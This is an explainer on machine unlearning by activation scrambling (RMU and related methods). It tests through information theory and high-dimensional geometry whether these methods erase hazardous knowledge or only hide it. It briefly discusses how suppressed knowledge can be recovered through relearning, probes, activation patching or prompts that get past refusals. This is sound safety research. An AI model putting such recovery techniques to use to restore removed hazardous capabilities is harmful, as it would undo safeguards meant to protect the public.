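# Does scrambling a language model's activations hide information or destroy it? A test by high-dimensional geometry

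## What scrambling does to a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Interest in it began with privacy. Data protection laws in the EU, the US and China now include some right to be forgotten (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026, *Forget What Comes Next*), and language models, the systems behind chatbots, can reproduce personal details from their training text. Deleting the source afterwards doesn't change the model. The computer scientist Shi Zenglin explains in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) that deleting a chat removes the conversation the app stored, but a model trained on that chat has merged it into its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and may still reveal someone's birthday. Copyright owners also want their work removed from models, and *Can AI Unlearn Music?*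 (Houghton, 2026) questions AI firms' claims that they can remove music after training.

Scrambling grew out of a different worry, that models hold hazardous knowledge. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. A model without the knowledge could not provide it even then. Training a new model on text with the hazardous material removed would achieve this but require a full training run, so most unlearning methods instead briefly train the finished model further. In scrambling, that extra training moves the model's internal state on the unwanted topics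 toward a random target unrelated to the text.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a typical model with 7 billion parameters). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zephyr-7B, an open model used in many scrambling experiments, has 32. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives, adds the result to that vector and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation, or hidden state.

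Attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) both add to the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, so the activation at the word "capital" can reflect which country the sentence is about. The MLP works on each token separately and consists of many small units, called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. After the last layer, an output head converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

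The activations are therefore a bottleneck. To complete a memorised sentence correctly, the model needs an activation that carries information about the next token. If scrambling spoils that activation, the model gets the answer wrong, regardless of what the other layers' weights still store.

### How RMU works

The best-known scrambling method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). In late 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues still counted it among the most widely used unlearning methods.

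RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to be removed. Li and colleagues used biology research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and passages on offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set holds text on which the model should stay unchanged, and for this they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computer science but did not train on them, because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets differed clearly in content. Retain text too similar to the forget set could teach the model the removed knowledge again.

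To set the training target, the researchers draw a random vector u with as many entries as an activation, each between 0 and 1, and rescale it to length 1. The target is c·u, where the number c sets its length. For Zephyr-7B they chose c = 6.5, which comes to roughly 0.1 for each of the 4,096 entries. The vector u stays the same throughout training.

There are two copies of the model, one frozen as a reference and one that trains. At each step a forget text goes through the training copy, and the forget loss measures how far its activations at one chosen layer ℓ lie from the target:

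forget loss = average over forget texts of (1/n) · Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, t runs over those tokens, and h(t) is the activation of token t at layer ℓ in the training copy. The double bars with the exponent stand for squared length: take the difference in each of the 4,096 entries, square it, and add everything up. A retain text goes through both copies, and the second loss compares them:

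retain loss = average over retain texts of (1/n) · Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The new symbol h₀(t) is the activation of the same token in the frozen copy. This loss starts at zero and grows with any drift on harmless text. Training then lowers the weighted sum:

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

For Zephyr-7B, α is 1,200, so a given squared drift on a retain text adds 1,200 times as much to the loss as the same squared distance from the target on a forget text. To remove two topics at once, training alternates between updates on biology and updates on cybersecurity.

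RMU updates only the MLP weights in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. For Zephyr-7B, ℓ = 7, and the other 29 layers keep their original weights. Neither loss involves questions or answers, so RMU does not teach the model to refuse or to prefer a wrong option.

An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the topic, instead of a random direction. Li and colleagues analyzed CUT and concluded that it worked by making the activations longer. The particular direction did not matter, they found, because a random vector of the same length worked just as well. They attribute the effect to later layers having trouble processing the enlarged activations.

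The random vector has to stay fixed during training, however. *Beyond Forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a related method, which adds the vector to the original activation. With one fixed vector, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous topics fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, accuracy ended at 53.1%, and the activations still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, because successive updates pushed them in unrelated directions and cancelled out. Changing the vector might weaken RMU less, since its vectors have no negative entries and so always point partly in the same direction.

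What would happen if the forget loss reached zero? Shkabrii and colleagues answer this by splitting the loss in two. Write h̄ for the mean of all forget-set activations in a batch. Then

average of ‖h − c·u‖² = ‖h̄ − c·u‖² + average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The first term on the right shrinks as the whole cloud of activations moves toward the target. The second shrinks as the cloud contracts and the activations of different tokens become more alike. Their example is an invented person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If every activation at layer ℓ reaches c·u, the later layers receive the same vector for both parents and must give the same answer about each one's job. However, training stops after a few hundred batches, when the loss may not be zero, and any remaining differences between tokens could still carry information.

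The same researchers measured how much contraction harms neighbouring facts. They taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them while trying to keep their majors. Accuracy on the occupations fell close to guessing. Accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight options.

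Later methods mostly keep this scheme and change the target:

- Adaptive RMU sets c from the length of the forget-set activations, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains.
- Random Steering Vector, from Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, adds a random vector to the original activation.
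- LUNAR, which *TULIP* (2026) summarises, aims for the region of activations where the model says that it cannot answer.
- ReVa replaces the random vector with one that stands for refusal.
- RAd and RAb, the two methods in *Beyond Forgetting*, add or remove a direction that stands for a concept such as truthfulness.
- SRMU, from *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), builds its target from entries of +1 and −1 and weights them by how much each feature matters for the forget text.
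- RMU-MCU, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), keeps c·u but applies the pressure only to the minor components of the activation, leaving out the dominant directions.

### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that most scrambling papers have used since. It has 1,273 four-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous material or leads up to it, and Li and colleagues removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU, which is some evidence that the public set is a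 fair proxy for the sensitive questions.

RMU never trains on the questions themselves. A model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so guessing scores 25%. The authors applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity, and checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
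|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The last column matters as much as the others, because a broken model can also score well on forgetting. Shi told 王 about an older unlearning method that left a model repeating a single word in answer to every question. Such a model could look excellent if it were measured only on how many private facts it leaked. The rival methods of 2024 had a milder form of this problem. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 43.8% and reduced its MMLU score by seven points.

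RMU did narrower damage. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its computer security score dropped from 65.0% to 45.0%. Its college biology score fell by about five points. Its score on the chemistry questions in WMDP, which RMU had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%.

The score of 31.2% is slightly above chance. On 1,273 questions, random guessing would score within about 2.5 percentage points of 25% in 95% of trials. The excess may come from knowledge that survived the scrambling, or from the model favouring a letter that is correct slightly more often than the others.

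### One score, two explanations

A score near 25% shows that the model no longer picks the right letter more often than chance. The score would be the same whether the fact was gone, sat untouched in the weights of a later layer, or survived in the activation in a form the later layers could not use.

Li and colleagues' linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the activations, did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But because RMU changes only three layers, they also wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later researchers have mostly taken the second view. Huu-Tien and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. *Beyond Forgetting* says that its own two methods may only mask knowledge and that the wider question is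 still in dispute.

Letter scores on multiple-choice questions establish little by themselves about whether unlearning destroyed a model's knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that had gone through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, reports that when the researchers ignored the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Those models come from many different methods, so the count doesn't show whether RMU in particular hides knowledge or destroys it.

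Deletion is easier to picture when the knowledge is stored in a separate part of the model. Anthropic has since described a design called GRAM, which adds separate groups of neurons to a model and lets only one group learn from text on a given subject, such as virology. The developer can later delete that group, which removes the capability. RMU starts from an ordinary model, in which nobody has separated the knowledge this way, so researchers have to measure whether RMU has removed anything.

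The first steps, which take the least work, are to define "destroyed", measure the angles and lengths of the activations, and use these to calculate what a linear readout could still recover. The next steps are to train probes on the scrambled activations and try to reverse the scrambling. We can say which claim of deletion the evidence supports only after these experiments.

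## Decide what "destroyed" would mean before testing

Suppose a developer scrambles a model on the history of canals. Before, the model completed "The Suez Canal opened in the year" with 1869, and now it gives a wrong year. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the term behavioural suppression for a change that blocks an output but may leave the knowledge recoverable. Anyone who calls the knowledge destroyed is claiming more than this, and could mean any of four things:

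- Prompt lost: the activations no longer determine which prompt the model received.
- Answer lost: the activations no longer carry the year in any form.
- Answer unreadable: no reader of limited power can extract the year from the activations. A reader is any program that takes activations and guesses the answer, such as a linear probe.
- Weights emptied: the weights can no longer produce the year, even if someone repairs or bypasses the scrambled layers, unless that person supplies the year again.

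Published scales are coarser. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) has three levels, and at the highest one neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain information that comes from the removed data. But whether an activation "contains" the year depends on who is reading it, so this level runs several of the claims together. They come apart in simple cases:

| Case | Prompt lost | Answer lost | Answer unreadable | Weights emptied |
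|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the question give the same activations, but different canals do not | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scrambling works like a cipher, and the later layers are intact | No | No | Yes | No |
| Every prompt gives the same activations, and the later layers are intact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The network has random weights and has never trained on text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
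| The prompt states the year, and the model never learned it | No | No | No | Yes |

If the answer is lost, the prompt is lost too, because the prompt names the canal and so fixes the year. A reader also can't extract an answer that is lost. Apart from these two implications, none of the claims guarantees another.

RMU aims for the case where every prompt gives the same activations. Even then, the weights would still hold information, because RMU doesn't change the layers after layer 7. If someone copied the original model's layer-7 activations for the Suez prompt into the scrambled model, the later layers would compute exactly what they did before, and the model would answer 1869. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) similarly describes unlearned models as having a few edited layers that filter the output while the knowledge stays in the other parameters.

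A claim about weights therefore needs its own test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and checked whether they recovered others that couldn't be guessed from the first ones. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy. Formal deletion guarantees are stricter still, since they compare the model with one that never saw the data.

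### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

"Carrying the year in any form" has an exact definition in information theory. It needs a set of prompts with different answers, because a single fact leaves no uncertainty for an activation to reduce. Say the developer asks equally often about the Erie Canal (1825), the Suez Canal (1869), the Kiel Canal (1895) and the Panama Canal (1914). Call the correct year S and the activations at the scrambled layer R. The uncertainty about S before anyone looks at R is its entropy:

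H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s) = 2 bits

Here p(s) is the share of prompts whose answer is s, in this case a quarter for each year. The mutual information between S and R is the amount by which R reduces that uncertainty:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

H(S|R) is the average uncertainty about S that remains after seeing R. If the activations identify the canal, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If they narrow the choice to two equally likely canals, the mutual information is 1 bit. "Answer lost" means that the mutual information is zero, as it is when the activations are the same for all four canals.

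The data processing inequality concerns what happens next. Suppose the later layers turn R into an output Z and receive nothing else about the prompt. Then

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;R)

Later layers cannot restore information that one layer's activations have lost, as in Shkabrii and colleagues' example of the florist and the game developer. This holds only if R includes the activations of all tokens. If only the last token's activation has lost the canal's name, attention can still copy the name from an earlier token.

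The inequality implies that a model that reliably gives the right years must have carried the information through every layer. If the model gives wrong years, we can't infer whether it lost the information at layer 7, at layer 30, or not at all.

### Why Shannon information is too strict a test

A scramble could multiply every entry of the activations by −3 and then shuffle the entries, the same way every time. The later layers would produce nonsense, but the mutual information would still be 2 bits, because anyone who knows the steps can reverse them. Reversing them is also processing, so the inequality applies in both directions, and the mutual information must be the same before and after the scramble.

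*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to BERT, an early language model. If no two sentences share the same activations, then the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and training cannot change that amount. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) has a similar result for a wider class of networks. With a finite set of inputs and no randomness, the mutual information between input and layer does not depend on the weights. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the same is true of information about the label, and the changes that researchers had measured during training were estimation errors.

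Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that activations are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, the kind of language model this report describes. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) The theorem has four assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and prompts have a maximum length.
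- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, any two different prompts give different final activations at the last token.

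The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in the measure-zero set, so the activations differ at the start of training. They still differ afterward, because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. The result extends to earlier layers when the activations of all tokens are taken together, since the final activation is computed from them.

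The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues may not cover a model scrambled by RMU, because the proof assumes the usual next-token loss and RMU trains on squared distances. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to other smooth losses, to the Adam optimiser and to each layer's last-token activation separately. The extended result probably covers RMU, so a finite number of training steps would almost surely stop short of making all forget-set activations coincide.

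This result assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Von Strauss excludes low-precision training and clipping, which caps large values, from the theorem. The theorem also requires only that the gap between two prompts be greater than zero, so the gap could be too small to use. In ordinary models, it seems large enough. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same activation. For Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was developed, the smallest distance was 0.002 after the first layer and 1.274 after the last. When von Strauss rounded activations to 4 bits, a few prompts had the same activation, mostly in deeper layers, but none did at 8 bits.

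Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It tolerates noise of up to half the smallest distance between the activations of competing tokens. Showing that scrambling has lost the prompt in practice would require evidence that it shrinks these distances to the size of the rounding error.

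### Keeping the prompt is not keeping the answer

The theorem holds even for a network with random weights. Such a network is untrained and contains no historical facts, but its activations still identify the Suez prompt. Because the canal determines the year, the activations also carry the full 2 bits of Shannon information about the year. Someone with a history book could recover the prompt from the activations and look up the date.

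Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right about the prompt, but for a fact that the model is supposed to recall from its weights, it guarantees only that the activations still contain the question. A Shannon test gives the same 2 bits for the original model, the scrambled model and the network that never learned anything, so it cannot distinguish them.

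The original model and the random network differ in how much work they leave for the reader. In the original model, some layer has already retrieved 1869 and put it in a form that the output head can use, whereas in the random network the reader has to supply the date.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by fixing in advance which readers count. Let V be a class of readers, for example all linear probes. Each reader f takes the activations and assigns a probability to every possible year. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the average loss of its best member:

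H_V(S|R) = smallest average of −log₂ f(correct year, given R), over all f in V

The usable information is the improvement over the best reader in the class that does not see the activations:

I_V(R→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R)

If V contains every possible reader, this quantity is ordinary mutual information, but with a narrower class it can be much smaller. Suppose the only canals are Suez and Panama, and two entries of the activation are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The product of the two entries is +1 for Suez and −1 for Panama. A reader that can multiply them recovers the full bit, but a linear probe trained on the loss above does best by ignoring both entries and giving each canal a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero.

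Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from it. But a human reader learns almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. Processing such as decryption can therefore increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

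Even if linear probes can't find the year at layer 7, they may find it at layer 20, because the layers in between may have decoded it. Anyone claiming that the answer is unreadable therefore has to specify the layer as well as the class of readers. Some codes might defeat any practical reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points to pseudorandom generators, whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from noise without the key. Nobody has shown that a few hundred batches of RMU produce anything like that.

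Readers are also limited by their training data, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes this limit in its definition. Pimentel and colleagues trained neural networks to identify parts of speech in Basque. The networks had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left when they used BERT's activations, but 0.29 bits when they used simple vectors that represent each word in isolation. BERT's activation determines the word, so it can't truly leave more uncertainty than the simple vector does. The networks hadn't seen enough examples.

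Success and failure therefore carry different weight. Any reader's average loss gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(S;R) ≥ H(S) − average loss of the reader

A single reader that recovers the answer is enough to refute "answer lost", while a reader that fails only supports a claim about readers of its own kind. But success can be misleading, because a probe trained on the Suez prompt can memorise 1869 and output it whenever it detects the canal. The developer therefore has to train the probe on some events and test it on others.

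The probe also has to predict the forgotten fact itself. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) reports that linear probes could still detect whether a text belonged to the forget set after every major unlearning method tested, and calls this residual knowledge. But scrambling mainly moves the forget-set activations, which should make membership easier to detect, so a probe could recognise every canal question without extracting any of the years.

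### A theorem on suppression without erasure

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem about the model's last step to show that information can disappear from the output but stay in the activations. R is now the final activation, C the text so far, and Z the token that the model produces. The output head multiplies R by a matrix W and adds a constant vector, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

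Now take a direction v of length 1. If moving R one unit along v changes all scores by the same amount, give or take ε, then v is ε-insensitive. Anything the model writes along v is nearly invisible in its output. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the activation into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)·v + ξ

The vector r₀ is the average activation, μ_S is the average position along v for answer S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. They assume that ζ is Gaussian with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the text and the answer. Then

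I(S;R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is Gaussian. The first bound is a signal-to-noise ratio, so the activation must hold more information when the answers lie further apart along v relative to the noise. The second bound limits how much someone who already has the text can learn about the answer from the output. This limit falls to zero as ε does, but the first bound doesn't depend on ε.

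The assumptions are more restrictive than they seem. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' set-up, R is a fixed function of the text, so the text and the answer together determine the noise terms. The noise can then be independent of both only if it never varies, which rules out Gaussian noise. The second bound has a related problem. Once the text is given, which fixes R, the only randomness left in Z comes from sampling, so I(S;Z|C) is zero whatever ε is, even for a model that gets every year right. The first bound is trivial for our example, because a quantity that takes only a few separate values, such as one position per year, has an entropy power of zero.

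Even without these assumptions, information can be suppressed in the output without being erased from the activation. Suppose the four canal years lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along v, the rest of the activation is constant, and ε is 0.01. A reader that measures the activation along v recovers all 2 bits. The argument behind the second bound, applied without conditioning on C, shows that the output carries at most 0.01² × 5 = 0.0005 nats, or about 0.0007 bits. Only experiments can show whether a real model has a direction this insensitive. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries, W will not normally have one for which ε is exactly zero.

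The theorem is harder to apply to RMU. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts RMU with methods that train on the output probabilities, since RMU's loss acts on an intermediate layer. About 25 layers lie between that layer and the output head. Applying the theorem at layer 7 would mean replacing W with this whole stack, which is not linear. How strongly the stack responds when an activation moves along v depends on where the activation already is, and RMU moves activations a long way. The later layers might not respond to differences near c·u that they would have responded to near the original activation, or those differences might no longer exist. The theorem cannot be used to determine which is true, but Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained generative probes on the activations of unlearned models, including RMU's, which is a more direct test.

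## Measure angles: why random vectors are nearly perpendicular

A developer who has scrambled a model can run the same text through the old copy and the new one and compare the two activations. The usual measure is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note on Zephyr-7B, compares activations this way at the last token of hazardous prompts. Starting at the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its forget loss, the original and scrambled activations differ sharply.

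We would expect such a drop in cosine even if the scrambling had removed no knowledge, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much knowledge the scrambling removed.

### Random directions in 4,096 dimensions

We compare a fixed direction w with a random direction u, both vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely for u. If we choose the coordinates so that w lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first entry of u. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical random direction is within about one degree of perpendicular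 to w.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the angle θ between a random direction and w. Its probability density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), because the directions at angle θ from w form a ring of radius sin θ with d − 2 dimensions. On a globe, where d = 3, these rings are the circles of latitude, and the circle 60° from the pole is 87% as long as the equator. In 4,096 dimensions, the ring at 87° is 0.4% the size of the ring at 90°, so almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to w.

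How unlikely is a larger cosine? Huu-Tien and colleagues prove a bound in *Beyond Forgetting* for any fixed direction w, such as one that stands for a concept:

P(|cos(u, w)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−(d − 1) · ε² / 2)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −4,095 × 0.01 / 2 ≈ −20.5, and the bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. The true probability is lower, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. For ε below 0.018, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

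The proof uses Lévy's lemma, which applies to functions on a high-dimensional sphere. Suppose moving a point never changes a function's value by more than the distance moved. Then the probability that the value at a random point differs from the function's mean by more than ε is at most the probability above. The cosine with w meets this condition because moving from u to u′ changes it by (u′ − u) · w. Since w has length 1, the absolute value of this change is at most the length of u′ − u. The mean cosine is zero because u and −u are equally likely.

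An elementary argument gives nearly the same number for cosines. The directions whose cosine with w exceeds ε form a cap on the unit sphere. Joining the cap to the centre makes a cone, and for ε up to about 0.7 this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²). The cap's share of the sphere equals the cone's share of the unit ball, so it is at most (1 − ε²)^(d/2). With ε = 0.1, the smaller ball has 99.5% of the unit ball's radius but only about a billionth of its volume, because volume grows with the 4,096th power of the radius.

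Huu-Tien and colleagues also measured the cosines between random vectors and the concept directions that probes had found for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. The values clustered around zero.

### Room for many features

A space with 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another. It holds far more that are near-orthogonal. Suppose we draw N random directions, which form about N²/2 pairs, and add up the bound over all pairs. As long as the total is below 1, some draw must keep every pair within ε. This holds for

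N < exp((d − 1) · ε² / 4)

If we allow cosines up to 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. At 0.2, it guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷. Random directions stay well apart even without selection. By a formula from Cai and colleagues, the closest two out of 100,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1.

Language models may use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present in the text:

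activation = z₁·a₁ + z₂·a₂ + … + z_m·a_m

A feature might be "this text is about a canal" or "the next word is a year". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also requires that no strength z be negative and that only a limited number of features be present at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many features fit if a linear reader must be able to recover each one. The reader for feature i takes the dot product of the activation with a vector bᵢ. If bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the result is

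zᵢ + Σ zⱼ · (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all other features j

The sum is interference from the other features. If at most k features are present, each with strength at most 1, and every overlap bᵢ · aⱼ is smaller than ε/k, then the total interference stays below ε. Near-orthogonal directions satisfy this, and a dimension on the order of k² · log m is enough for m features, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension. The k² factor covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 50 features of strength 1 would typically change a reading by only √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11.

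Garg and colleagues also proved that linear readers need nearly this many dimensions, whereas nonlinear readers need only about k · log(m/k). A model could therefore store features that nonlinear readers can recover accurately but linear probes cannot.

Their analysis also shows that each feature's direction needs to be near-orthogonal to the vectors that read the *other* features. The features' directions don't have to be near-orthogonal to each other, though simplified accounts often say they do. So to judge whether a target vector disturbs an answer, we should measure its angle with the reader's vector b, which may differ from the direction along which the model writes the answer.

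### Adding or removing a random vector

Suppose a reader b of length 1 separates the Suez Canal from the Panama Canal, and scrambling adds a random vector of length c to every activation. The reading becomes

b · (a + c·u) = b · a + c · (b · u)

With c = 6.5, the extra term is typically about 6.5 × 0.016 ≈ 0.1 in size. It is the same for both canals because u stays fixed, so the gap between the Suez and Panama readings does not change. This would be true even if u pointed straight along b. A newly trained probe can correct for the shift by moving its threshold. The small overlap helps components that cannot adjust, such as the later layers, though these may still fail because the activation is longer.

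Removing a random direction changes the activation just as little. Subtracting the component (a · u)·u removes a fraction cos²(a, u) of the activation's squared length, which is 1/d on average, or about 0.02%. Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that training a model to remove a random direction is unlikely to make it forget. Experiments that remove a chosen direction to bring knowledge back can use a random direction as a control, since removing it should change almost nothing.

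This argument applies if scrambling *adds* a vector. Fully minimizing RMU's forget loss would be more destructive, because the loss is smallest when every activation equals c·u. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the trained model as, roughly, injecting a large random vector into the residual stream. If that is accurate, most of the original activation is still there.

### Why a low cosine does not show loss

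Take an activation a of length r and add a perpendicular vector v of length c. The dot product of a with a + v is still r², because v contributes nothing. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(r² + c²). So

cos(a, a + v) = r² / (r · √(r² + c²)) = r / √(r² + c²)

For c = 4r this is 1/√17, or 0.24. The activation has turned by 76°, and yet subtracting v restores it exactly.

The angle to the target direction doesn't show whether the original activation survives. The cosine between the new activation and v is c / √(r² + c²), or 0.97 when c = 4r. The whole original activation is still present as the remaining 1/17 of the squared length, so strong alignment doesn't prove that only the random vector is left. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* investigates how this alignment depends on c.

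The cosine between different prompts' scrambled activations can also mislead a developer who wants to know whether scrambling has merged them. Suppose the Suez and Panama activations both have length r and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. If scrambling adds the same perpendicular vector of length 4r to both, their cosine rises to (0.5 + 16)/17 = 0.97, although the distance between them is still r. Measuring distances, or subtracting the average scrambled activation before computing angles, is a better test.

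An activation can lose information and still have a high cosine with the original. For example, if the component that distinguishes the answers makes up 1% of the activation's squared length, deleting it leaves a cosine of √0.99 ≈ 0.995.

| Change to the activations | Cosine with the original | Can someone who knows the change undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same perpendicular vector, four times as long | 0.24 | Yes, by subtraction |
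| Multiply every entry by −3 | −1 | Yes, by division |
| Replace every activation with the same random vector | About 0 | No |
| Delete the component that distinguishes the answers (1% of squared length) | 0.995 | No |

### RMU's vector is not centred on zero

The calculations so far assumed that a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. RMU's target vector breaks this assumption because none of its entries is negative. Li and colleagues specify that each entry is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Huu-Tien and colleagues repeat this in their 2025 paper.

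The angle between two such vectors follows from two averages. An entry drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2, and its square has a mean of 1/3. Before rescaling, the dot product of two independent vectors is therefore close to d · (1/2) · (1/2) = d/4, and each vector's squared length is close to d/3. Rescaling does not change the angle, so

cos(u, u′) ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 0.75

For the all-ones vector, which has a 1 in every entry and length √d, the dot product with u is about d/2:

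cos(u, all-ones) ≈ (d/2) / (√(d/3) · √d) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

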